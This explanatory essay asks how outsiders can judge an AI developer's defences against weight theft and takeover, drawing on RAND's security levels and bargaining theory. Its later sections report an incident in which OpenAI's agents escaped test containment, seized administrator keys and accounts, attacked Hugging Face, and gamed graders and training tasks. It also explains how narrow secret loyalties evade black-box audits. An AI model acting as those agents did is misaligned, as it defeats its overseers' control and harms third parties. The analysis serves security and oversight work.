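# Judging and proving how secure a rival AI developer is

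## Why would a competitor care whether a rival's AI can be stolen or taken over?

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems. Competitors and foreign governments watch these companies closely and mostly ask what they intend. A separate worry is that someone else will steal or take over a company's AI. An outsider might accept the AI under its present owner but still fear that a foreign intelligence service, a criminal group or a disloyal employee will get control of it. To assess that risk, the outsider has to judge the company's security from a distance, and a bad judgement could lead it to attack a rival it had no need to fear.

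### What a thief would copy and what an intruder would control

*Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A model has billions of them, and together they represent what it knows, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) quotes researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, who argue that weights deserve special protection because they are the product of the computing power, data and research that went into training, and a thief may get the use of all that at a tiny fraction of the price. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a closed model, whose owner keeps the weights private, in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

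*Control infrastructure* means the accounts, keys, code, training pipelines, monitoring and people around a model's weights. Together they determine what the model learns to do, who may instruct it and whether anyone can stop it.

At a simplified AI developer, not modelled on any one company, the weights are stored as very large files in a data centre. When customers use the model, software copies those files into the memory of many specialised chips, which do the calculations. A second cluster of chips, in another part of the building or another country, trains the next version using data and grading rules that engineers have written. The engineers log in with personal accounts, and cryptographic keys unlock the storage. A monitoring team checks the logs for odd behaviour, and a few managers can approve a new version or shut one down.

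*Theft* means that an unauthorised party obtains a usable copy of the weights. The thief needs to get the files out only once, but then needs its own chips to run them. In a *takeover*, an unauthorised party, an insider or the model itself gains effective control of the system where it already runs, including the use of the owner's chips and electricity. For example, an intruder with an administrator's account could change the grading rules used in training so that the next version obeys someone else's hidden instructions. The intruder could also stop the monitoring team from seeing what the existing model is doing and secretly use it.

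Theft of an AI is harder to undo than a takeover. A developer that notices a takeover may still be able to cut the power, but stolen weights cannot be "unreleased", as Wasil and colleagues put it.

A developer's *security posture* is how well its defences as a whole would hold against a given class of attacker. The class must be specified because defences that stop a criminal gang may do little against a state. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, at or slightly below the third level of RAND's five-level scale. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), that rating suggests they can withstand conventional cyberattacks but not espionage by technically advanced states. The Financial Times report relies on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI,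 Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

There is little track record to compare such ratings with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no known case of weight theft that had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. That is somewhat reassuring, but a competent thief would keep the theft secret. A developer can also lose control of its AI without a theft. In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems, and days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*).

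### Intentions, behaviour and custody

People who worry about a rival's AI tend to conflate three questions: what the rival wants, what its AI would do, and who will control that AI next year.

A developer with good intentions and a well-behaved AI can easily have poor security. Suppose the developer wants to sell software and has no interest in dominating anyone, and its AI follows instructions and refuses to help with weapons. A competitor could verify all this and still not know whether someone could steal the AI or take it over.

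Worse, a model may stop behaving safely once someone else controls it. A closed model refuses dangerous requests because its owner trained it to and filters what users can do with it. CBS News quotes the cybersecurity researcher Justin Cappos as saying that the safeguards on models whose weights anyone can download "can be bypassed. They're effectively meaningless." A thief with stolen weights is in the same position as someone who downloaded them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a thief has none of the reputational, legal or commercial reasons for care that a legitimate developer has.

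Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario in which a developer's intentions are about as good as a competitor could ask for, yet it can't control who runs its model. An American developer has a very powerful new model and decides to pause further work for at least a few months, until it has adequate safeguards. It plans to ask the government to intervene if it can't find any. While discussions continue, a foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and develops the model quickly without the safeguards.

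Most work on reassuring a worried adversary deals with aims. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One difficulty, which they call the type shift problem, is that decision-makers change and so do the aims of those who stay, so proof of good intentions today does not settle what anyone will want later. Capture of the AI makes this problem worse, since the new decision-maker may be someone the old one would never have accepted. The two cases need different remedies, because a sincere promise of restraint does not stop a thief, and better security does not prevent aims from changing after an election or the arrival of a new chief executive.

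A *tolerable rival* is one whose AI a competitor would rather leave alone than attack, as long as its present owner controls it. *Preemption* is sabotage, attack or seizure meant to stop a rival's AI before an expected harm. Doubt that a tolerable rival can keep control of its AI can make it a target for preemption, because the competitor has to act before the AI is captured. Once a hostile party has a working copy, attacking the original owner achieves very little.

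### A worked illustration

This example uses illustrative numbers that nobody has measured. A competitor can leave a rival alone or preempt it. If it leaves the rival alone, it loses 10 arbitrary units if the rival's owner keeps control of the AI (the ordinary loss from having a strong competitor) and 200 if a hostile party captures the AI by theft or takeover. If it preempts the rival, it loses 40 in total.

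If *p* is the chance of capture, leaving the rival alone has an expected loss of 10(1 − *p*) + 200*p*, or 10 + 190*p*. Preemption looks better when that exceeds 40, which means *p* is above (40 − 10) / (200 − 10), or about 16%.

Now suppose the rival is one of two types. A secure rival has a 5% chance of losing its AI to a hostile party, and an insecure one has a 30% chance. The competitor can't tell them apart from outside and thinks each is equally likely, so it estimates the risk at 17.5%, the average of the two.

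| What the competitor believes | Chance of capture | Expected cost of leaving the rival alone | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival is secure | 5% | 19.5 | Leave it alone |
| The rival is insecure | 30% | 67 | Preempt, at 40 |
| Either, with equal probability | 17.5% | 43.25 | Preempt, at 40 |

So the competitor attacks a rival that is secure but cannot prove it, though it would have left that rival alone if it had known. The competitor ends up worse off too, losing 40 instead of 19.5.

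But the competitor would hold off if it put the probability that the rival is secure at just over 57% instead of 50%. Evidence about a third more likely to come from a secure rival than from an insecure one would be enough to raise its estimate that far. In this example, then, the rival needs much weaker evidence than the word "verification" suggests. It would need stronger evidence if the competitor started with a lower estimate or stood to lose more if the rival's AI were captured.

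The calculation also leaves out several factors, most of which count against attacking. For example, it assumes that preemption works. If the attack has a 10% chance of failing and leaving the competitor with both the original danger and the losses from attacking, the threshold rises to about 18%, and attacking a rival of unknown type is no longer worthwhile. If the attack fails half the time, the threshold is about 37%, and the competitor does better not to attack even a rival it knows is insecure.

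Retaliation is also missing. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear powers will remain vulnerable to one another despite advanced AI, so even a state with huge AI-driven advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. A cost of 40 might describe a deniable act of sabotage, but it is far too low for an open attack by one nuclear power on another.

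The competitor's 17.5% is a guess, and it may be a poor one. Karl Mueller argues in the same volume that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, regardless of its real state, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that rivals will act on rumours of a breakthrough. They could also act on a rumour of a breach.

The arithmetic also leaves out morality. It counts the people an attack would hurt as part of the 40, and it allows a competitor to attack someone for a crime that a third party might commit.

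Finally, a competitor has more than two options. It could also help the rival tighten its defences or act against the likely thief. Wasil and colleagues list disrupting the attacker's cyber operations in advance among the American government's options when a theft seems imminent.

Patell and Guest observe that writers on preventive conflict over AI disagree widely about how likely it is. The illustration can't settle how often a real government would conclude that it should attack, but it does show that a government could attack a secure rival without malice or stupidity on either side, simply because it doesn't know that the rival is secure.

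### Why the secure rival cannot just say so

A secure rival may not be able to reassure a competitor just by telling the truth. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) helps explain why. It starts by asking why wars happen at all, since they are costly and two rational sides should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting.

In his example, two parties are dividing $100. Either can force a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each, and any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off. But if each is certain it would win, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both.

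Rational parties can hold such incompatible beliefs because each has *private information*, things it knows about its own strength or resolve that the other does not. Fearon argues that private information alone does not explain a fight, since the two could share what they know and avoid it. But each also has *incentives to misrepresent* what it knows. A weak state gains by looking strong, and a strong one sometimes gains by hiding its strength. In his model, a statement that the speaker can make without giving anything up has no effect on what the other side does, because the listener knows that the speaker would say whatever got the best response.

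The same argument applies to secure and insecure AI developers. If the competitor spared every rival that announced good security, an insecure rival would announce it too. The competitor would then learn nothing from the announcement, go back to its 17.5%, and attack. An announcement can be informative only if making it has some downside that an insecure rival would not accept.

Even a true and detailed account of one's strength can help the rival who hears it, as Fearon illustrates with the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence on Russian forces and knew better how far its own army had improved, and most historians think that its government would have accepted a compromise. But Japan could not close the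 gap in beliefs by talking, because Russia had no reason to believe its claims about the quality of its troops, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

A developer with excellent defences has a similar problem. Claiming to be secure without evidence persuades nobody, but a full account of which systems hold the weights, who can access them and how the alarms work would help a thief.

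The parallel is imperfect because Fearon's states know their own strength, whereas a developer may be wrong about its own security. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that hidden cyberattacks could lead a state into a confrontation without knowing that an adversary had already compromised it. A developer that had been compromised without knowing it could sincerely say that its weights were safe, and even a perfect lie detector would not reveal the breach.

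Fearon's second explanation for war is that two sides may understand each other perfectly and still fight because one cannot commit to keeping a bargain. He distinguishes two cases. In a *preemptive* war, the advantage of striking first is so large that neither side can trust the other to wait. In a *preventive* war, a declining state attacks now because it fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. A competitor's fear that a rival's AI will be captured is closer to the preventive case, because the harm lies in the future, but the competitor fears a change in who holds the power more than a change in how much power there is.

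The commitment problem still applies to security. A developer that proves in March that its defences are good has not committed to funding them in November, when it may be short of money or rushing out a new model. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to the period before one state builds AI far beyond human ability, and concludes that the inability to commit is the more dangerous. *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Gartzke's reply to Fearon, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, so whether a particular war breaks out depends partly on chance. On either view, believable evidence of good security would remove one reason to attack but leave others.

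### Who wants to know

What counts as believable depends on who is listening, and on what the listener could do with the answer.

A regulator has the easiest position. It can have legal power to demand documents, send inspectors and order repairs, so it doesn't need sabotage. A developer may be tempted to look better defended than it is to a regulator, but worse defended to a government that might share the cost of security. After the Financial Times report, according to ProtoThema, Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats needed more investment and co-operation between government and industry. That may well be true, but a company that wanted help would say the same, and by Fearon's logic the listener should take that motive into account.

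A firm that fears a rival's weak security cannot lawfully raid the rival's data centre, but it can lobby, complain to the authorities, or speed up its own work. Speeding up is probably the most common way this fear causes harm. A firm that expects a reckless third party to soon steal the leading model has less reason to hold back its own. In the loss-of-control scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, company leaders refuse their safety team's request for a pause on the similar grounds that less cautious actors would get there first.

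Only a rival state is likely to have both the means and the motive for preemption in the full sense. It may also wrongly assume that a private developer acts for its government. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as an extension of American state power. A government that thinks this way will treat a company's assurance about its security as a statement by an adversary.

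The competitor may well also be the one trying to steal the AI. The attackers in the Financial Times report were hackers linked to China and other states, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) treats cyberattacks, or the threat of them, as a way to keep a leading developer from rushing ahead. If an American developer tried to reassure Chinese officials by showing them how well it protects its weights, it would be revealing its defenses to one of the attackers they are meant to stop.

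## What do security levels tell an outsider about theft?

The five-level scale behind the Financial Times report comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which tried to give companies and governments a common way to discuss how hard a model is to steal. Without one, two companies could both sincerely call their security robust and mean very different things. A security level identifies the strongest class of attacker that a developer could probably stop, which makes claims easier to compare. It doesn't give the probability that someone will steal the weights, which is what the competitor in the opening example needed.

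### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials, security staff at leading AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. With their help, it sorted attackers into five classes of *operational capacity*, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and infrastructure devoted to a single operation.

It then listed 38 *attack vectors*, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Some are mundane, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into giving up a password. Others include bribing staff, planting a job candidate, tapping a cable and seizing the building with soldiers. RAND found real-world evidence for the vast majority of them.

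Mundane attacks can be very effective. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The breach of the password manager LastPass began on an employee's personal computer, through a flaw in media software that the vendor had fixed more than two years earlier.

Next, the experts scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score describes one operation against an average technology company with only basic defences, except where the vector is a way of defeating a particular defence. A step counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. The scores also account for whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. RAND describes the published figures as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion, so multiplying them together would not give the chance that a well-defended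 company loses its weights.

RAND used the scores to help decide which defences belong at each level. If a vector scored above 1 for OC3 attackers but not for weaker ones, the defences against it went into SL3. Eight vectors were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so only companies worried about states, rather than just criminals, need to defend against them. RAND then adjusted the lists with the experts, for example to require several layers of security in case one fails.

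The table gives each level's attacker and a few of its benchmark measures. The figures for people, time and money come from RAND's definitions, which a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints in full.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Rough upper size of one operation | Some benchmark measures |
|---|---|---|---|
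| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login; a log of access to sensitive files; internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort (OC2) | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; guarded data centres; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; an insider-threat programme; two independent layers of security |
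| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state infrastructure | Isolated storage; hardware that protects the weights even while chips compute with them; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | A network with no outside connection; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

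The steps between levels are large. Each class has a ceiling, so an operation with thirty professionals is too big for OC3 and counts as OC4. A developer at SL3 may therefore be vulnerable to an attacker only somewhat stronger than a criminal syndicate. States can also do more than the budgets suggest, because they can reuse tools and access they paid for years ago.

The benchmarks don't try to stop insiders until SL3, though RAND warns that insiders are among the biggest risks to a developer at SL2. Most of RAND's analysis of states assumes a foreign agency working in secret. Protecting a developer is much harder in a country whose own intelligence services use state power against organisations at home, so the same measures may give less protection there.

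The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, and disagreed on details at SL3. Above SL3, they disagreed about fundamentals. Some said weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them is cut to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. An outsider told that a developer meets SL4 is therefore relying on a much more contested judgement than one told that it meets SL2.

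### What it would take to reach the top level

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) begin to work out what a developer would have to build to reach it. The draft (version 0.1, March 2026) comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that brings together security engineers from leading AI developers, government specialists and data-centre operators.

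The draft is an *overlay* on NIST SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls, which many high-security organisations already use. An overlay keeps the catalogue's wording and adds what a particular kind of system needs. This one covers 43 controls in ten families, including access control, staff screening and supply chains. NIST is developing its own AI overlays in a project now called Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems.

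Thiergart and colleagues chose these controls because they take years to put in place. The task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The buildings take far longer than six months to construct, and they follow rules for American intelligence facilities. The protected rooms have continuous walls, double-door entrances that admit only authorised people, and shielding against stray radio signals. They may have windows only where safety codes require them.

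Chips take even longer, because the draft calls for AI chips that can block the computer around them from reading their memory, and a manufacturer has to design that feature in from the start. Thiergart and colleagues say that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor for part of this protection, and that commercial chip makers don't plan for physical attacks.

Staff security is the other measure that takes a long time to put in place. The draft sorts every job into five levels of sensitivity, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each higher level. Only people at the top level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times.

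A developer that implemented all 43 controls would still not reach SL5, because the draft leaves out most of the ordinary controls that a high-security organisation also needs. Outsiders should also distinguish a developer that operates at SL5 from one that could get there in six months, since only the defences already in place protect against a theft now.

The draft leaves open whether private background checks can catch a foreign state's agent without the government's help. It also leaves open whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned training data, and whether encryption can protect long-distance links between data centres against a state. If encryption can't, developers may have to move large files on encrypted physical media, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

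Under the draft, a company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies that its facilities meet the rules. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. A rival has good reason to doubt that it does, because by Fearon's logic it would expect the officer of an insecure company to sign too.

### Why protected weights do not mean protected know-how

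A developer could keep every copy of its weights safe and still lose the knowledge that went into making them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend RAND's scale to *algorithmic insights*, the techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These can be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months because of better methods.

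Insights are also much harder to secure than model weights. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and a developer can keep them on a few servers. An insight may be recorded in code and in a slide deck, and fifty researchers may know it. Some of the most important insights could be explained in a short conversation, so a thief may only need to overhear a phone call or get a researcher talking at a party.

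Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, most of them from the earlier report. Six are new, including former employees, people who look over a researcher's shoulder, and elicitation, which means getting someone to reveal information without realizing it. The twenty experts who contributed judged several vectors feasible even for amateurs, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

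The study defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. Their main principle is *compartmentalisation*, or dividing the know-how so that few people hold all of it. At ISL2, the company informally limits know-how to the teams that need it. At ISL3, it does so formally, with lists of who may see what. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments and the company restricts its researchers' foreign travel. ISL5 also bans remote work and may include living quarters on site.

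These measures add to suitable protection for the weights, and a company may reasonably choose different levels for the two. It might aim for level 4 for its weights and stay at level 2 for its know-how. A competitor that hears only the level for the weights could badly overestimate how well the company keeps its secrets.

How much this should worry the competitor depends on the thief. Anyone with the chips to run stolen weights can use them immediately, but using stolen know-how takes computing power, data and skilled engineers. A criminal gang would probably have to sell the know-how, while a state with its own data centres could use it in every model it trained afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. Someone who stole the method before it was published could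 have used it to improve every later model, though the theft alone would not have given them a finished one.

Some insights lose their value within weeks because others discover them independently or find something better. Stealing know-how probably helps a thief build a dangerous AI sooner more often than it provides a finished one. A competitor that mainly fears a hostile party running the rival's model next month should care more about the weights than the know-how, and one looking several years ahead should care about both.

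### How companies' own levels compare

Some developers have their own numbered or named levels, which are easy to confuse with RAND's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both of which RAND cites in their 2023 versions, base the safeguards a model needs on how dangerous it is, so a company's "level 3" may describe what a model can do. RAND bases its levels on the attacker, and SL3 describes who would probably fail to steal the model.

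The two kinds of level overlap when a company names the attackers its safeguards should stop. RAND found that companies' policies often did this, and it designed its scale to align with those policies. But in 2024 it also found that the policies had not yet defined concrete plans for security measures. For example, a company that only promised to resist criminal hackers would have set a goal similar to SL3 without explaining how it would meet that goal.

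An outsider has to check which attackers a company's current standard excludes to translate it into RAND's terms. SL3 covers both criminal syndicates and insiders, because RAND judged that stopping either takes a similar amount of investment. A standard that covers outside criminals but excludes senior employees with legitimate access would therefore meet only part of SL3.

The outsider also has to ask which copies of the model the standard covers. RAND considers five settings: training, research, the company's own internal use, public access over the internet, and copies that another organisation runs on its own premises. A company might protect the model very well in its main data centre but much less well in a partner's building. The company may also choose which of its models the standard covers, as the SL5 draft allows.

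A published standard describes what a company intends to do, and the company can change or withdraw it. That makes it weaker evidence than a description of defences already in place, even when the two use the same words.

### What "SL3" leaves open

Even if the competitor in the opening example learned for certain that its rival was at SL3, it would not know whether the chance of capture was 5% or 30%.

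More invented numbers show why. Suppose criminals and insiders, whom an SL3 developer can probably stop, have a 2% chance of stealing the weights this year. A state agency's standard operation, which SL3 is not designed to stop, would have a 60% chance of succeeding. If *q* is the chance that a state mounts one this year, the chance of theft is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.6*q*.

With the same defences, the chance of theft is about 5% if *q* is 5% and about 30% if *q* is 48%. Given the losses assumed in the opening example, preemption starts to look better once *q* passes about 23%. An outsider can't tell from the rating whether it has, because *q* depends on how much foreign governments want the model and what else their hackers are busy with.

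The chance of theft also depends on the period considered. A steady 5% chance each year adds up to about 14% over three years and 19% over four, which is above the competitor's threshold of 16%. RAND's levels don't specify a period, so a competitor has to choose one. It should probably use the time until the model is obsolete or until the rival's defences are due to improve.

RAND's 2024 report covers theft, copying and imitation of the weights, but not attacks that change a model or stop it from working. A rival could therefore be very hard to steal from and still be at high risk of a takeover.

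"SL3" can also mean either a goal or a checklist. The goal is to stop OC3 attackers, and the checklist is RAND's estimate of the minimum needed to do this. A company could complete the checklist and still fail to stop them because of one forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine. Extra spending on software security would not make up for that copy, or for an engineer who takes bribes. Another company might skip some items and reach the goal another way. RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a company that claims SL3 has not passed a RAND test.

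The levels therefore help an outsider more in identifying weak security than in confirming strong security. A competitor that learns a rival's engineers keep the weights on their laptops can be fairly sure that the rival is below SL2. But if the rival has all of the SL3 measures, the competitor knows only that it has done what most experts would expect of a company at that level.

That may still be enough to change a decision, because the competitor in the opening example needed only modest evidence to hold off. A believable SL3 rating could easily provide that evidence if the alternative was SL1. The competitor would learn much less from the rating if a rival's safety depended on whether a foreign state had decided to steal from it.

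### Stronger attackers, same defences

A developer can become less secure even if its defences stay the same. RAND's feasibility scores reflect experts' judgments of what attackers could do at the time, and RAND warned that some scores could change substantially. AI that helps attackers is an obvious reason to expect such changes.

AI could make existing kinds of attack cheaper. RAND defines an OC3 operation as roughly the work of ten experienced professionals over several months. If AI systems could do most of that work, two people with little money could mount an equally capable operation. The developer would stop each OC3 operation as reliably as before, and could honestly keep calling itself SL3, but it would face many more of them. One group with a 2% chance of success is a minor worry, but if ten such groups act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%, which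 on its own is above the competitor's threshold.

AI could also make new kinds of attack possible. If an AI system regularly found flaws that ten good professionals would have missed, the SL3 checklist might no longer stop a criminal group. A company that had followed the checklist would then have fallen below SL3 without changing anything, and an outsider relying on last year's assessment would not notice.

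The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models makes both possibilities hard to dismiss, though it does not show how well a leading developer's weight storage would have held up. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws first, and a company with large amounts of computing power may be better placed to do so than a gang. Overall, AI could help either side more. Even so, a security level should at least include a date, because old ratings deserve less trust the faster attackers improve.

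### Can anyone keep out a state?

Some of RAND's experts thought that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. If they are right, no developer can reach the top security level, and a rival that claims to have reached it is mistaken or lying.

Attackers have breached American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. The public record probably understates the problem, since many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND concluded that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also argues that current best practice falls short, and predicts that on the present path AI will be automating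 AI research before any developer reaches SL5.

Other experts told RAND nearly the opposite, that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker. That seems hard to reconcile with the history of breaches, but it shows how little experts agree about the strongest attackers, whose methods are mostly secret.

The best reply to the pessimists is that SL5 guarantees less than they suppose. RAND defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, so some may still succeed. Weights are also harder to steal than most secrets because they are so large. A spy can memorise a password but not several terabytes of numbers, so limiting how fast data can leave the building protects weights better than it protects most secrets.

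A competitor can leave a developer alone even if the developer isn't secure against states, as long as the chance of capture stays below the competitor's threshold for attacking. Better security lowers that chance by reducing the number of operations that could succeed. According to RAND, the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 ones. A developer that actually reached SL4 would mainly have to worry about the OC5 operations.

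This is less comforting for the most advanced developers than for others. A state that can run only a few top-priority operations might well use one to target the best AI in the world, and Thiergart and colleagues expect states to have strong incentives to do so. So for a leading developer, the objection still has force at SL4, and a competitor would be reasonable to keep worrying.

However, the worried competitor should be clear about which thieves it has in mind. Very few states can mount an OC5 operation, and a competitor that is one of them can leave itself off the list. If a great power believes a rival has reached SL4, it only needs to fear theft by a few other great powers, and it may know a good deal about their capabilities.

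## How would one tell whether a rival could lose control of its own system?

RAND's levels do not cover takeover, so an outsider needs other evidence to judge it. Defences against theft protect secrecy, while those against takeover must protect *integrity* and *command*. Integrity means that the model and its training data are what the owner believes them to be. Command means that the owner's instructions take effect and nobody else's do.

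Some security measures, such as screening staff, help prevent both theft and loss of control, but others only protect secrecy. For example, a cap on how fast data can leave a building doesn't stop an intruder who only needs to get a few lines of text in. Some anti-theft measures could even make a takeover easier. If a company cuts the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, as some of RAND's experts wanted, a spy has fewer people to bribe, but a faction inside the company also needs fewer allies.

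The competitor in the opening example cares about capture by either theft or takeover. Suppose the chance of theft is 5%, the chance of takeover is 15%, and the two are independent. Each is below the competitor's threshold of about 16%, but the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95 × 0.85, or about 19%. A rival that proved only that its weights were hard to steal would leave the larger risk, takeover, unaddressed.

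### Tampering with what goes into a model

Someone who wants to control a model could tamper with its training data, the code that grades its answers in training, or the finished weights. Crude tampering makes the model worse, and engineers would probably notice. A subtler saboteur would give the model a secret loyalty, which *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) defines as an objective that favours a specific actor and is activated by a private condition. As the title indicates, testers who can question a model but not look inside it may miss a narrow loyalty. In the paper's tests, extreme prompts also drew some loyal-looking answers from ordinary models, so a suspicious answer doesn't prove tampering.

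Questioning is a weak way to find a rare activating condition. If the condition comes up in one conversation in a million, 100,000 random test conversations have only about a 10% chance of triggering it, and a 95% chance would take about three million. A competent saboteur would choose a much rarer condition.

The main safeguard is a *provenance record*, a signed and dated history of the data, code and settings that went into each version of a model, and who approved them. Two people should have to approve every change, and the engineers who train the model should not be able to edit the record. An outsider with some access could pick entries at random, check that they match the stored files, and look for changes with only one approver. Gaps in the record would suggest poor control. A complete record is weaker evidence of good control, because it shows who approved a batch of data but not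 whether the data was harmless.

Training can also go wrong without a saboteur. When OpenAI investigated the models behind the July attack on Hugging Face, it found that one agent (an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps) had been set a training task of recreating a program it could not see. The agent obtained the program anyway and copied it, and the grading system rewarded it for a perfect answer. Attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure became more common over one of the training runs that produced the main model. A provenance record for that run could have been flawless, since nobody had made an unauthorised change.

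### Weights that never left the building

A hypothetical developer stores its weights securely enough that it would stop nearly every state operation against them. A foreign intelligence service recruits one of its engineers, who helps select training data. In March he adds a small batch of examples to a collection of billions. The finished model works normally, except that it follows the service's instructions when they come with a particular phrase. By June the model is writing much of the developer's software, including the training code for the next model.

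An outsider inspects the company in July. The logs show no large transfer of data, because there wasn't one. The weights on the servers match the digital fingerprint the company took when training ended, because the tampering happened before then. The list of administrators is short and correct, and the managers sincerely say they control their model. The checks for theft correctly find none, but a foreign service can still command the system.

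The inspector's best chance of finding a problem is the provenance record, which might show that the March batch had one approval instead of two, or came from a source nobody can identify. But if a second engineer approved the batch without checking it, the entry would look normal. The record would then help only after someone noticed the model misbehaving, when the company could use it to work out which versions to discard. The company would then have to retrain from a version made before March and check everything the model had written since June.

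The loyalty could also spread to the next model. But because the weights never left the developer's systems, the developer can still turn the model off once it knows about the tampering. A competitor that discovered the tampering could therefore simply warn the developer.

### Stolen keys and administrator accounts

An intruder can control a model without altering it by giving orders as its owner. An administrator's account may be enough for this, but a *signing key* can be more useful. Computers accept any credential signed with the key as genuine, so an intruder who holds the key can keep making new credentials after defenders delete the old ones.

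OpenAI's own agents obtained such a key on July 13, 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, it belonged to an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. Six days later, agents running on a different model found key material that the earlier ones had left behind and used it to become administrators again. They then gained administrator control of a research cluster and obtained credentials for OpenAI's cloud systems. During the clean-up, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

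The agents had also replaced a trusted software image, and other machines could have loaded the substitute without anyone knowing. OpenAI found no evidence that any did, and it reported no effect on customer data or products. But for a short time, agents controlled part of the infrastructure that was supposed to contain them, which fits the definition of a takeover, though a limited one.

The most important safeguard here is to divide powers among accounts and people. An account that runs experiments should not be able to issue credentials, and using a signing key should take two people. The company should keep its logs on a system that its administrators cannot change. An outsider could ask the company to match every administrator account to a named employee, a check those 22 accounts would have failed. The outsider could also ask it to show when it last replaced its keys.

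### When a developer's own agents get out

The July incident began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The test environment was meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be looking for clues about how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could cheat it. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

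The containment failed because it depended on a shared service with unknown flaws. Detection also failed, even though staff saw several warnings. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. A security alert followed on June 27, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, responders discovered that someone or something had gained administrator access to the service, and they took the service offline. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders in charge of the July 5 response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

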